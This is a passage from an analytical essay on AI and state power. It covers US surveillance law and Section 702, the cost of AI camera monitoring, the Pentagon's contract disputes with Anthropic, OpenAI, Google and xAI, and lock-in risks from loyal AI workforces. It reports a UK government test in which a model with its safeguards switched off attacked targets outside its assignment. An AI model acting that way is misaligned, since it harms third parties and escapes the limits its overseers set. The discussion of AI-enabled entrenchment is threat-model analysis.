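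Protests are the hardest case to classify. Police who use face recognition to identify everyone in a crowd of 5,000 are not looking for an individual suspect, as they would be if they identified only a man filmed breaking a window, but 5,000 people are hardly a population. It still makes more sense to count this as mass surveillance, because the software may compare each face with a database covering much of the country, and the police can use the same system at the next protest. If the definition required a minimum number of people, a government could watch one protest after another without ever meeting it.

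### The Fourth Amendment and data for sale

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant, based on probable cause, to search private property or records. But under the third-party doctrine, courts long gave little protection to information that people had voluntarily shared with a company. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel claims in *I’m glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026) that Americans have no Fourth Amendment protection for any data they share with a third party. That claim was too strong even when he published it.

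In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week or more of a phone's location records from its carrier. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the third-party doctrine did not apply because phones are so much a part of daily life that people do not meaningfully choose to share their location.

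The Court went further on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its records for phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's, and about two hours of his movements. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location history, but the Court held, six to three, that the police had conducted a search, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that people carry smartphones to use what is on them, so they do not give up constitutional protection by accepting an app's terms. Alito, who had written about practical protections in 2012, dissented. The Court left a lower court to decide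 whether the warrant was adequate.

In both cases the government had compelled a company to hand over data. Neither ruling settled whether an agency needs a warrant to buy the same data from a willing seller, as Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out. The FBI buys such data. Its director, Kash Patel, said the bureau's purchases of commercially available information are consistent with the Constitution and have produced "some valuable intelligence" (quoted by My Privacy Blog).

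*Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) reports that most government bodies that have considered the question have concluded that buying data is a valid way around the Fourth Amendment. Tokson disputes the assumption that the amendment can never apply to a purchase. A law-review note, *End-Running Warrants*, concedes that people reasonably expect their location records to stay private, but argues that the amendment does not reach a purchase on the open market. The disagreement is over whether the amendment protects people only from a government that forces its way into their records, or also from one that learns where they have been. The first reading allows the purchases, while under the second, paying for the records should make no difference. *Chatrie* gives some support to the second reading, but until a court decides whether the amendment covers purchases, an agency's lawyers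 can defend them in good faith.

Senator Ron Wyden calls the government's warrantless purchases of data "an outrageous end run around the Fourth Amendment" and considers them especially dangerous now that AI can comb through the data. Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance* reports his remark and describes a bipartisan bill that would require a warrant for such purchases.

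The law on public video is no clearer. The Court said in *Carpenter* that people keep some Fourth Amendment protection in public (quoted in Root, 2026, *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case*), but it has not said how much. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* lists number-plate readers, drones and face recognition at protests among the open questions.

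### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was the main legal basis for collecting foreigners' communications from American companies. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence drew up procedures each year for a special court to approve. Agencies could then require companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

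When one of those foreigners writes to an American, the agencies get the American's messages too. The FBI can then search the database for that American by name, email address or phone number without a warrant. Successive governments have argued that the FBI needs no warrant because the agencies collected the messages lawfully. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* recounts how a federal judge in Brooklyn disagreed and ruled that such searches for one US resident's messages had violated the Fourth Amendment, although she allowed the evidence. The essay also cites a 2022 surveillance court opinion that counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests and for the 19,000 campaign donors.

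The FBI has since cut these searches sharply. Its own figures, in *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), show 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The bureau introduced stricter internal procedures in 2023, and Congress wrote them into law the next year. The FBI reports that 98.9% of the searches reviewed complied with the rules. At that rate, about 80 of the 2025 searches would have been improper. The fall is good evidence that internal rules can work, but weaker evidence that they will last, because the people who follow them answer to the government that wants the searches.

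Section 702 was repealed automatically on 12 June 2026. The House had voted in April to renew it until 2029, but in June the Senate refused by 52 votes to 47 to take up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Collection continues because the law keeps existing court authorisations in force until they expire, as Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. In March the court reportedly approved another year of surveillance. That approval expires on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

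After that date, without a new law, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly get such orders for hundreds of thousands of people. In November 2026 supporters were trying to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Civil-liberties groups wanted a separate debate and a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages.

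### The price of watching every camera

Dwarkesh Patel estimates the cost of mass surveillance. He assumes that the United States has 100 million security cameras and that an AI model analyzes one frame from each of them every ten seconds. Models process images as tokens, small units of data for which developers charge. He assumes 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of $0.10 per million tokens, roughly what a good openly available model costs to run.

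One frame every ten seconds is 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year. For 100 million cameras, that is 315 trillion frames and 315 quadrillion tokens a year, which would cost about $31.5 billion to process. Patel rounds this to $30 billion. Human guards could not do the job, because even if each watched 20 screens, five million would have to be on duty at any moment, and covering every hour of the week would take more than 20 million employees.

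Patel expects a given level of AI capability to become ten times cheaper every year. The table shows the cost if prices fall at that rate and at two slower rates.

| Fall in price each year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $15.8 billion | $7.9 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 5-fold | $6.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $252 million |
| 10-fold | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $32 million |

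Past prices give some support to the faster rates. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. However, the steepest falls were recent and may not last. Much of the saving came from small models matching the performance of larger ones, and a model that costs $0.10 per million tokens is already small. Chips improve much more slowly than tenfold a year. There might also be too few chips, because the scheme would need about twenty times as many tokens as Google said in October 2025 it was processing across all its products.

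The sum also leaves out everything except the model. Shops and householders own many of the cameras, so the government would have to buy, request or compel access to them. Somebody would have to transmit and store the video. If the model raised a false alarm on one frame in a million, it would raise 864,000 a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take 9,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A second model could dismiss many of these alarms, but it would also make mistakes.

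In other respects the estimate is too high. Most frames show empty scenes that simple motion detection could discard, and specialised face-recognition software costs less to run than a general model. A government also doesn't need every camera. It could learn a great deal about its opponents from a few thousand around stations, squares and party offices. Even if prices only halve each year, the cost of processing will soon be modest for a state that spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence. Access to the cameras will probably remain an obstacle for longer, and it depends largely on law.

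### Unrest and face recognition in China

The best evidence on what governments do with such technology comes from face recognition, an older kind of AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined almost three million Chinese government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with more than 9,000 episodes of unrest reported in the news. In the quarter after unrest in an area, its local government bought more face-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras.

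Places that expect trouble buy more face-recognition AI, so it is difficult to tell whether the purchases reduce unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that makes protests more likely, since local officials cannot control it. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology. This suggests that the technology suppressed protest, but those places may also have had better-organised police or made more arrests.

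Firms that won a government contract also produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for commercial customers. A government that buys AI to control unrest may therefore help its AI industry advance. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same researchers found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. This is a correlation, and some of those governments might have bought the equipment anyway.

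The study provides little evidence about whether American officials would use AI in this way, because China's local governments faced far weaker courts and newspapers than an American agency would. But it does suggest that surveillance technology works well enough to affect protest, and the systems it examined were much less capable than those now on sale.

### What large-scale analysis is good for

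Intelligence agencies analyse data in bulk because they often don't know whom to suspect. A hacker or a terrorist cell may be visible only as a pattern across thousands of records. NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026) reports that Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), told Congress that the government credited Section 702 with helping to disrupt terrorist attacks, trace fentanyl ingredients to China and detect Chinese hackers in a transport hub's network. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702 material, according to Michigan Public (2026).

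Searches for Americans can also protect them. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (Senate Republican Leader, 2026) quotes officials as saying that such searches gave diplomats critical information about American hostages before negotiations for their release. AI might also make some surveillance less intrusive. If software reads a million messages and passes three to an analyst, people see fewer private conversations than if analysts had read the messages themselves.

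These are serious benefits, though outsiders cannot check most of the secret evidence for them. But nearly all the examples concern foreign targets, whom Anthropic was willing to help the government watch. The evidence that bulk domestic collection works is much weaker. In 2014 the federal privacy oversight board examined the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records and could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

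Even if AI now gives the NSA the tools it lacked to use those records well, terrorists are hard to find because they are rare. Suppose there are 1,000 plotters among 330 million residents, and a system wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It will flag about 330,000 innocent people. A government looking for its critics has an easier task, because there are millions of them and it may not mind intimidating some other people as well. The same system could therefore discourage dissent quite effectively while doing little to prevent attacks.

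### Why a contract would exclude what the law forbids

Dorf asks why Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance and autonomous weapons by name, when the Pentagon's proposed contract for "any lawful purpose" arguably excluded both already. He argues that mass surveillance is unlawful, and that using autonomous weapons under current conditions would probably violate international law because they would do too little to spare civilians.

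He thinks Anthropic was right not to trust the department to interpret the law correctly and obey it. The NSA's phone-records programme shows why a company might lack that trust. As Dwarkesh Patel recounts, the NSA used the Patriot Act of 2001 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on the theory that some of them might be relevant to a future investigation. A secret court order authorised the programme for years. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the act had never permitted it. Under a lawful-use clause, a supplier that objected in 2010 would have been told that the programme was legal, and could not have read the court order authorising it.

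Some mass surveillance is lawful, or at least no court has ruled otherwise. An agency can buy location data in bulk and have a model build profiles from it, and its lawyers will have a respectable argument that this is lawful. Dorf himself accepts that mass surveillance could be legal in some circumstances. An explicit exclusion of mass surveillance would cover those circumstances, and would still apply if Congress later loosened the law.

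Dorf infers that the department refused the exclusions because it wanted to use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That may be true, but a department with no such plans could still object to letting a supplier judge its conduct, particularly when the supplier's terms are vague. Patel supports Anthropic's stand but says he would probably have declined its models too if he had been in charge.

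Explicitly banning mass surveillance also leaves room for interpretation. Patel predicts that no government will ever call its own programme mass surveillance. A developer that wants to enforce the ban must therefore find out what an agency is actually doing. Anthropic apparently had to ask Palantir whether Claude had been used in the Maduro raid. It would have been less likely to notice if an analyst's routine questions about a spreadsheet concerned the movements of everyone in Ohio.

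## Whether control over AI matters more than a military campaign

About a week into the war with Iran, the economics writer Noah Smith argued in Asia Times that a dispute over a software contract could be critical for the future of the nation and of the species. He meant the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. From the defence side, Maginnis (2026), in *Pentagon’s AI battle will help decide who controls our most powerful military tech*, called it the opening battle over who controls this century's most powerful military technology. Neither of them says outright that the contract mattered more than the war, but one can reach that conclusion from five premises:

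1. AI may soon be the strongest instrument of state power. Smith expects it to be one of the most powerful weapons ever made. Dwarkesh Patel predicts in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that within 20 years AIs will make up 99% of the workforce in the military, the government and private business.
2. The same systems serve war, intelligence and administration. Dean Ball, who drafted the White House's AI action plan, made this point on a podcast from the Hoover Institution (2026). The Pentagon uses language models to find its way through personnel rules and, on classified networks, to analyse intelligence and perhaps recommend targets.
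3. These systems weaken existing checks on rulers, because they can replace people who might have refused an order. Kulveit and colleagues and Forethought argue this, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.
4. Terms set early tend to persist. Fattahi (2026), in *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic*, thought the dispute almost certain to set a precedent for how AI companies supply national-security customers.
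5. A single campaign usually has more bounded effects. This premise mostly goes unstated, but MacAskill and Moorhouse do observe that the world came out of the last century's chaos and tragedy richer and freer.

If all five are true, control over developers and usage limits could matter more in the long run than the outcome of any one campaign. There is already good evidence that the systems are general-purpose, since the same Claude product used for office work was later used in targeting software. It is much less clear how powerful AI will become, how long early terms will last and how far the effects of a war will reach.

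### Evidence that AI is becoming powerful enough

The argument that control over AI matters more than a military campaign rests on a forecast. People who expect AI to transform state power generally admit that no current model rivals an army. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, the United States will not let a private company dictate how it may be used, but he also says that today's models obviously do not rival the American military. Patel thinks the military probably doesn't yet use language models for mission-critical work.

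AI capability has grown quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete on half its attempts, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at under four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By May 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. However, the tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and a system that fails half the time would be too unreliable to take over the work of a tax office.

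The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models can attack computer networks. In September 2026 it reported on a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. A supply-chain attack reaches victims through software they rely on. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed one against targets outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A state would want a model that can carry out such attacks, but one that attacks targets outside its assignment would be a poor weapon.

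Persuasion is useful to rulers because people they have convinced need less policing. In a 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to continue. They estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year. Together these increase "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year. Improvements after training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add roughly another threefold by Anthropic's informal estimate, for a total of more than 30-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, so once AI systems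 do about as much research as humans, total research effort would grow at close to AI's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this progress would be uneven, because slow or expensive experiments would still hold back fields such as drug development. Governments would not speed up much either. They compare this to living through a century of ordinary technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They worry that people would make bad decisions as a result, but the same lag is also a reason to doubt that armies and ministries would adopt the new technology as fast as laboratories produced it.

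A state could gain a great deal by copying AI systems that are competent but not brilliant. A human analyst takes decades to raise and train. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that developers can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, and that the copies can pool what they learn afterwards. It concludes that AI is unlikely to plateau near human level, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted, although limits on computing may determine how far it advances. Ball imagines intelligence agencies with tens of millions of analysts instead of the thousands they have now.

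Many forecasters expect slower progress. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2050, if it arrives this century. The survey's definition requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A government could replace many of its analysts well before AI meets that standard, and the institute suspects that its median expert is underestimating progress. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was mid-2030 when MacAskill and Moorhouse checked it in February 2025. By July 2026 it had moved to October 2032, even though models had improved a great deal. The Metaculus question also requires success at robotics, which might explain part of the later date.

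### Why the effects may be slow anyway

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor can accept nearly all of the test results and still reject the conclusion that AI will soon transform the state. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, long after a developer has built it. Somebody has to turn the model into a product, users have to learn it, and organisations have to change their rules and structure. A better model does not remove these obstacles. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. Nearly a year after the first "thinking" models came out, hardly anyone was using them. In a talk for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates capability from reliability and warns that tests of a model do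 not show whether a product built on it is useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. That makes the view hard to test, but they have made two predictions that could fail. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation result from Hackenburg and colleagues is an imperfect test of the second prediction, because donors end up with less money but often want to give to a good cause. It should still lower one's confidence that trained humans will keep up with AI at persuasion.

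Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence from past predictions. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of rapid AI progress, wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. They call his technical forecasts "eerily accurate" but say his forecasts of social effects mostly pointed the wrong way, which he has conceded. Claims about how AI will affect state power are claims about social effects. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly criticize writers who treat AGI as something that would dissolve any human institution.

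However, the argument from slow adoption is weaker for governments than for hospitals or law firms. A hospital needs its doctors and patients to cooperate before AI changes how it works, but an agency can break into a foreign network, and police can run face recognition on a crowd, without the consent of the people affected. Armed forces can also order their staff to adopt a tool. But the Pentagon's staff seem to get less out of its chatbots than private users do, so wide access does not guarantee effective use.

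Narayanan and Kapoor's view also partly supports the conclusion it seems to undermine. They want people to worry less about how fast capabilities improve and more about deployment, and usage limits are rules about deployment. Even if AI is only as important as railways or electricity, it will still matter who decides what the state may do with it. The sceptics' case is, however, a good reason to expect more time to set those limits.

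### How early terms could become hard to reverse

Lock-in is an arrangement of power that has become very hard to reverse. Early decisions about AI could produce it through precedent, contracts, technical dependence or entrenched rulers. Some of these are likely to last much longer than others.

Precedent matters most where no law settles the question. Patel argues that once mass surveillance works, the only remaining barrier is the political expectation that the government does not do such things. He praises Anthropic's refusal because it helps to set that expectation. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the norms governments are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how large their drone armies become. They also point out that the last significant international agreement on outer space has survived almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. But that treaty has been easy to keep, because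 few states could reach orbit and none could profitably mine an asteroid. A norm against domestic surveillance would be harder to keep, because the government could break it immediately.

Contracts have proved much less durable. According to Ball, the Pentagon agreed to Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons under President Biden in the summer of 2024, and renewed them under President Trump a year later. Under Secretary Emil Michael took over the AI portfolio that August and read the contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he decided the officials who had signed the first ones had been "asleep at" their posts. The department then sought to reopen the terms. Wildeford notes in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that neither side has publicly explained the reversal.

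Technical dependence could make a supplier's terms last longer, because a customer that cannot replace the supplier has to accept them. The Pentagon's reliance on Anthropic shocked its own leaders, according to Fortune, but the department soon found substitutes. Patel expects replacement to become harder. For example, Claude might write the code for Amazon's cloud services, which the Pentagon also uses, and a supplier is hard to remove when its work is in every other supplier's product. Dependence can also protect the customer's terms if the developer relies on government contracts and permits.

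The most worrying possibility is that rulers become entrenched. No dictator has been able to guarantee his supporters' loyalty. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. They compare this to how constitutions and scriptures help institutions survive for centuries, since each generation can copy the text unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because people have always reinterpreted their scriptures, whereas a workforce of identical copies might leave nobody able to do so.

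MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the power. Two rivals with equal prospects might both prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on getting everything, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share. The same applies within a country. Almost everybody can now support a rule against one person taking over the government, but later the people in a position to take over will resist such a rule.

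This is a strong argument for setting rules early, but it does not show that early rules last. The premise that "terms set early tend to persist" is plausible for a regime with a loyal automated army but doubtful for a clause that an official can reopen after a year. Linking the two requires showing that losing the clause would make such a regime more likely, and by how much.

### An invented calculation

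The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a military campaign kills 50,000 people who would each have lived another 40 years, a loss of 2 million life-years. Suppose also that AI might help a small group rule a country of 340 million people for 30 years without answering to anybody. If each year under that rule counts as a 5% loss, as though every resident had lost about 18 days of it, the total loss would be 340 million × 30 × 0.05, or 510 million life-years.

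Control over AI then matters more than the campaign if it shifts the probability of that outcome by more than about 0.4 percentage points (2 million divided by 510 million). This threshold depends heavily on how long the rule lasts and how bad it is.

| Length of the rule | Loss per year | Total cost in life-years | Break-even shift in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 5% | 510 million | 0.4 points |
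| 10 years | 5% | 170 million | 1.2 points |
| 30 years | 1% | 102 million | 2.0 points |
| 10 years | 1% | 34 million | 5.9 points |

The highest threshold is 15 times the lowest, and it would be hard to show that either set of assumptions is unreasonable. Some unaccountable governments have been tolerable for most residents, and others have murdered millions of them. If the regime lasted 300 years at a 5% loss, the threshold would fall to 0.04 points. Assuming a long enough lock-in can make almost any effect on control outweigh almost any war, which is a good reason to distrust the method for very long durations.

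MacAskill and Moorhouse set a different test. They call a development a grand challenge if decisions about it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least one part in a thousand, on a scale from painless extinction to the best achievable civilisation. The invented regime would barely pass. Its 340 million residents are about 4% of humanity, so even if they were certain to lose 5%, humanity would lose about 0.2% over those 30 years. Control over AI would be as important as MacAskill and Moorhouse think only if the regime lasted much longer, treated people much worse or spread beyond one country.

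### What one contract term could change

A single clause might shift the probability by far less than 0.4 points. Suppose that the regime has a 2% chance of arising over the coming decades, that a contractual ban on mass surveillance has a one-in-four chance of surviving long enough to matter, and that there is a one-in-five chance that the government cannot get round it by using another model. If the ban then cuts the risk by a fifth, it lowers the probability of the regime by 0.02 percentage points, about a twentieth of the lowest threshold in the table. These figures are also guesses, but anyone who thinks the clause would reach that threshold would have to argue that they are too low by a combined factor of about 20.

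The most obvious difficulty is that the government can use another model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) points out that the department has already deployed dozens of open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Patel expects such models to be good enough to watch camera feeds by 2028, even if every leading developer refuses to help. A refusal might also drive the government towards suppliers with weaker limits, but it might instead persuade other developers or Congress to adopt similar limits. Patel's case for the refusal depends on such effects, which could easily be larger than anything the clause achieves by itself.

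A law that bound every agency, whatever model it used, could do more. If it cut the 2% risk by a quarter, the reduction would be half a percentage point, enough to exceed the lowest threshold but not the others. No measure could reach the highest threshold, 5.9 points, because that is more than the entire 2% risk. Anyone who believes that control outweighs the campaign even under the mildest assumptions must therefore believe that unaccountable rule is fairly likely.

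The calculation so far compares a small change in the probability of the regime with all the harm the war would do. That comparison is right for judging which matters more, but not for deciding what to work on, because hardly anyone can stop a war alone. An activist with a 1% chance of preventing the campaign would save 20,000 life-years in expectation. The contract clause would save about 100,000 under the harshest assumptions about the regime and about 7,000 under the mildest, so it may be reasonable to work for the clause even though its effect looked trivial compared with that of the whole war.

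### Why wars are hard to compare with control

Many campaigns have bounded effects, but the claim that all do is badly wrong. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary wanted a short punitive war against Serbia. The war that followed killed roughly ten million soldiers and helped bring the Bolsheviks to power in Russia, where the Communist Party ruled for some seventy years. War can also remove a dictatorship. About 900 people died in the Falklands war of 1982, and the Argentine junta that lost it gave way to an elected government the next year. A campaign can therefore entrench or end unaccountable rule without AI. If the invented campaign escalated and killed ten times as many people, the thresholds would also rise tenfold, to about 4 points in the worst case for the regime and 59 in the mildest.

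The deaths in a war already under way are certain, whereas rule by a small group with a loyal AI workforce is a conjecture. Multiplying the harm of such rule by its probability is meant to allow for this, but nobody knows the probability. The sum is also open to a moral objection, because it counts a loss of 18 days a year for each of 340 million people as worse than 50,000 killings. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, among others, denies that small losses to many people can outweigh a grave harm to a few. But the 5% loss would not be spread evenly, since a real regime would imprison or kill some people and leave others mostly alone. Scanlon's objection has less force against a regime that does grave harm to many.

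Capable models might also spread until nobody controls them. Smith says developers have already given the whole population a potentially devastating weapon, with hardly any safeguards except those they build in. If he is right, control over a few companies matters less than the argument assumes, and protection against private attackers matters more. Forethought accepts that the spread of AI might make a coup harder. But Patel doubts that it would protect citizens from their government, because he thinks AI amplifies the authority everyone already has, and the government starts with a monopoly on violence.

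The most serious problem with the comparison is that wars affect who controls AI. Governments loosen limits when they are fighting. The United States entered the First World War partly because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning, and it later signed a treaty forbidding the practice. But within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Wars sometimes produce new limits too, but usually after the fighting has stopped. The use of gas in the First World War, for example, led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

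The 2026 dispute only partly followed this pattern. Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, and WBUR (2026) both note that Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk just before the military used Anthropic's tools against Iran. But the department had wanted the limits removed since the previous autumn, so the war with Iran did not cause the demand. The raid on Venezuela probably made the dispute worse, because Anthropic's question about that operation alarmed Michael.

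In the invented example, a war that killed 50,000 people and raised the probability of the 30-year regime by 0.4 percentage points would do about as much harm through the higher probability as through the deaths. Someone who cares mainly about control over AI would then have almost as strong a reason to prevent the war as someone who cares only about the deaths.

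## The kinds of limit that can be placed on an AI system's use

A developer can restrict what a government does with an AI system through a contract clause, though this is often the easiest limit to undo. The developer can also train the model to refuse a task, or run the model on servers it controls and block the task there. Lawmakers can forbid the task no matter which model an agency uses. How well each limit works depends largely on who can change it later and who would notice a violation.

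### Contract terms and the meaning of "lawful"

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can rewrite it whenever they both agree. The developer may have to learn of a customer's breach from an integrator or a newspaper, and its main remedy is then to stop supplying the model. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, and that it did not expect this to happen.

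A customer may also get the model through another company's contract. In 2023, OpenAI still banned military use, but the Pentagon could access its models through Microsoft, whose cloud service was not subject to the same policies, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is filling the gap left by Anthropic*.

A lawful-use clause lets the customer exploit every gap in the law, such as the lack of a clear ban on buying personal data in bulk. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* describes xAI's terms as allowing any purpose the department "deems" lawful. Every such clause probably works this way in practice when the law is ambiguous.

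Citing particular laws in a contract adds limited protection, because an agency must obey the Fourth Amendment whether or not the contract mentions it. The citation makes a violation of the law a breach of contract too. A supplier usually can't sue over a search of somebody else's records, but it could stop work over the breach. A clause adds more protection if it holds the agency to the law as it stood on a certain date, or if it forbids something the law allows. OpenAI says its contract does both.

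### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

OpenAI has published more of its terms than the others. Its agreement of late February 2026 lets the department use its models for "all lawful purposes". The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, so this exclusion may cover very little.

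The original text also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but an agency could comply by putting some constraint on its own monitoring. Employees and customers objected, and Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the wording left legitimate questions unanswered about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI announced an added term that the system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The department accepts that this covers deliberate tracking with commercially bought data.

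The addition is a gain because it goes beyond what courts have so far required. However, the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow an agency to collect Americans' records while looking for somebody else. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. Such use would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the department and OpenAI could sign one.

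OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today, so its models would have to stay within them even if the government later loosened them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether contract language can do this. The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's claim. It specifies a date for one document, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which it cites for its testing requirements. The phrases "applicable law" and "Department policy" carry no date, and a court could well read them as whatever is in force when the department uses the model. This may soon matter, because President Trump ordered an update to the directive less than four months after the agreement.

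Google's agreement followed in April, and its terms are known mainly from a report by The Information. Tom's Hardware quotes wording that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's contract, and one could read the condition as permitting mass surveillance with enough human oversight. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called its terms "aspirational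 language with no legal restrictions".

Even less is public about xAI. A defence official confirmed to Axios in February that the company had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems, and *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Anthropic alone held out for two exclusions. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that courts have split over the government's response.

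| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | All lawful uses | All lawful uses |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional use, including with bought data | "Should not" serve mass surveillance without appropriate oversight | No exclusion reported |
| Autonomous weapons | Excluded where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" serve them without appropriate oversight | No exclusion reported |
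| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google helps adjust them on request | Not reported |
| Evidence | Extracts that OpenAI published | Press reports of the contract | A defence official and press reports |

Outsiders still cannot check most of this. The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that only one of the released contracts, OpenAI's, covers use on classified networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumes that the other seven companies with classified agreements accepted OpenAI's terms, but the reports on Google suggest that the terms differ.

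### Behaviour trained into the model

A trained limit, unlike a usage policy, affects what the model will do at a customer's request. In a letter published by Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) draws this distinction between "policy-level restrictions" on users and "model-level safeguards".

Developers set out the behaviour they want in a model specification. OpenAI's, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by authority, so that a user cannot override the rules OpenAI puts at the top. The 2025 version lists mass surveillance among the harms OpenAI's models should never facilitate. Anthropic published its equivalent, a constitution, in January 2026. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

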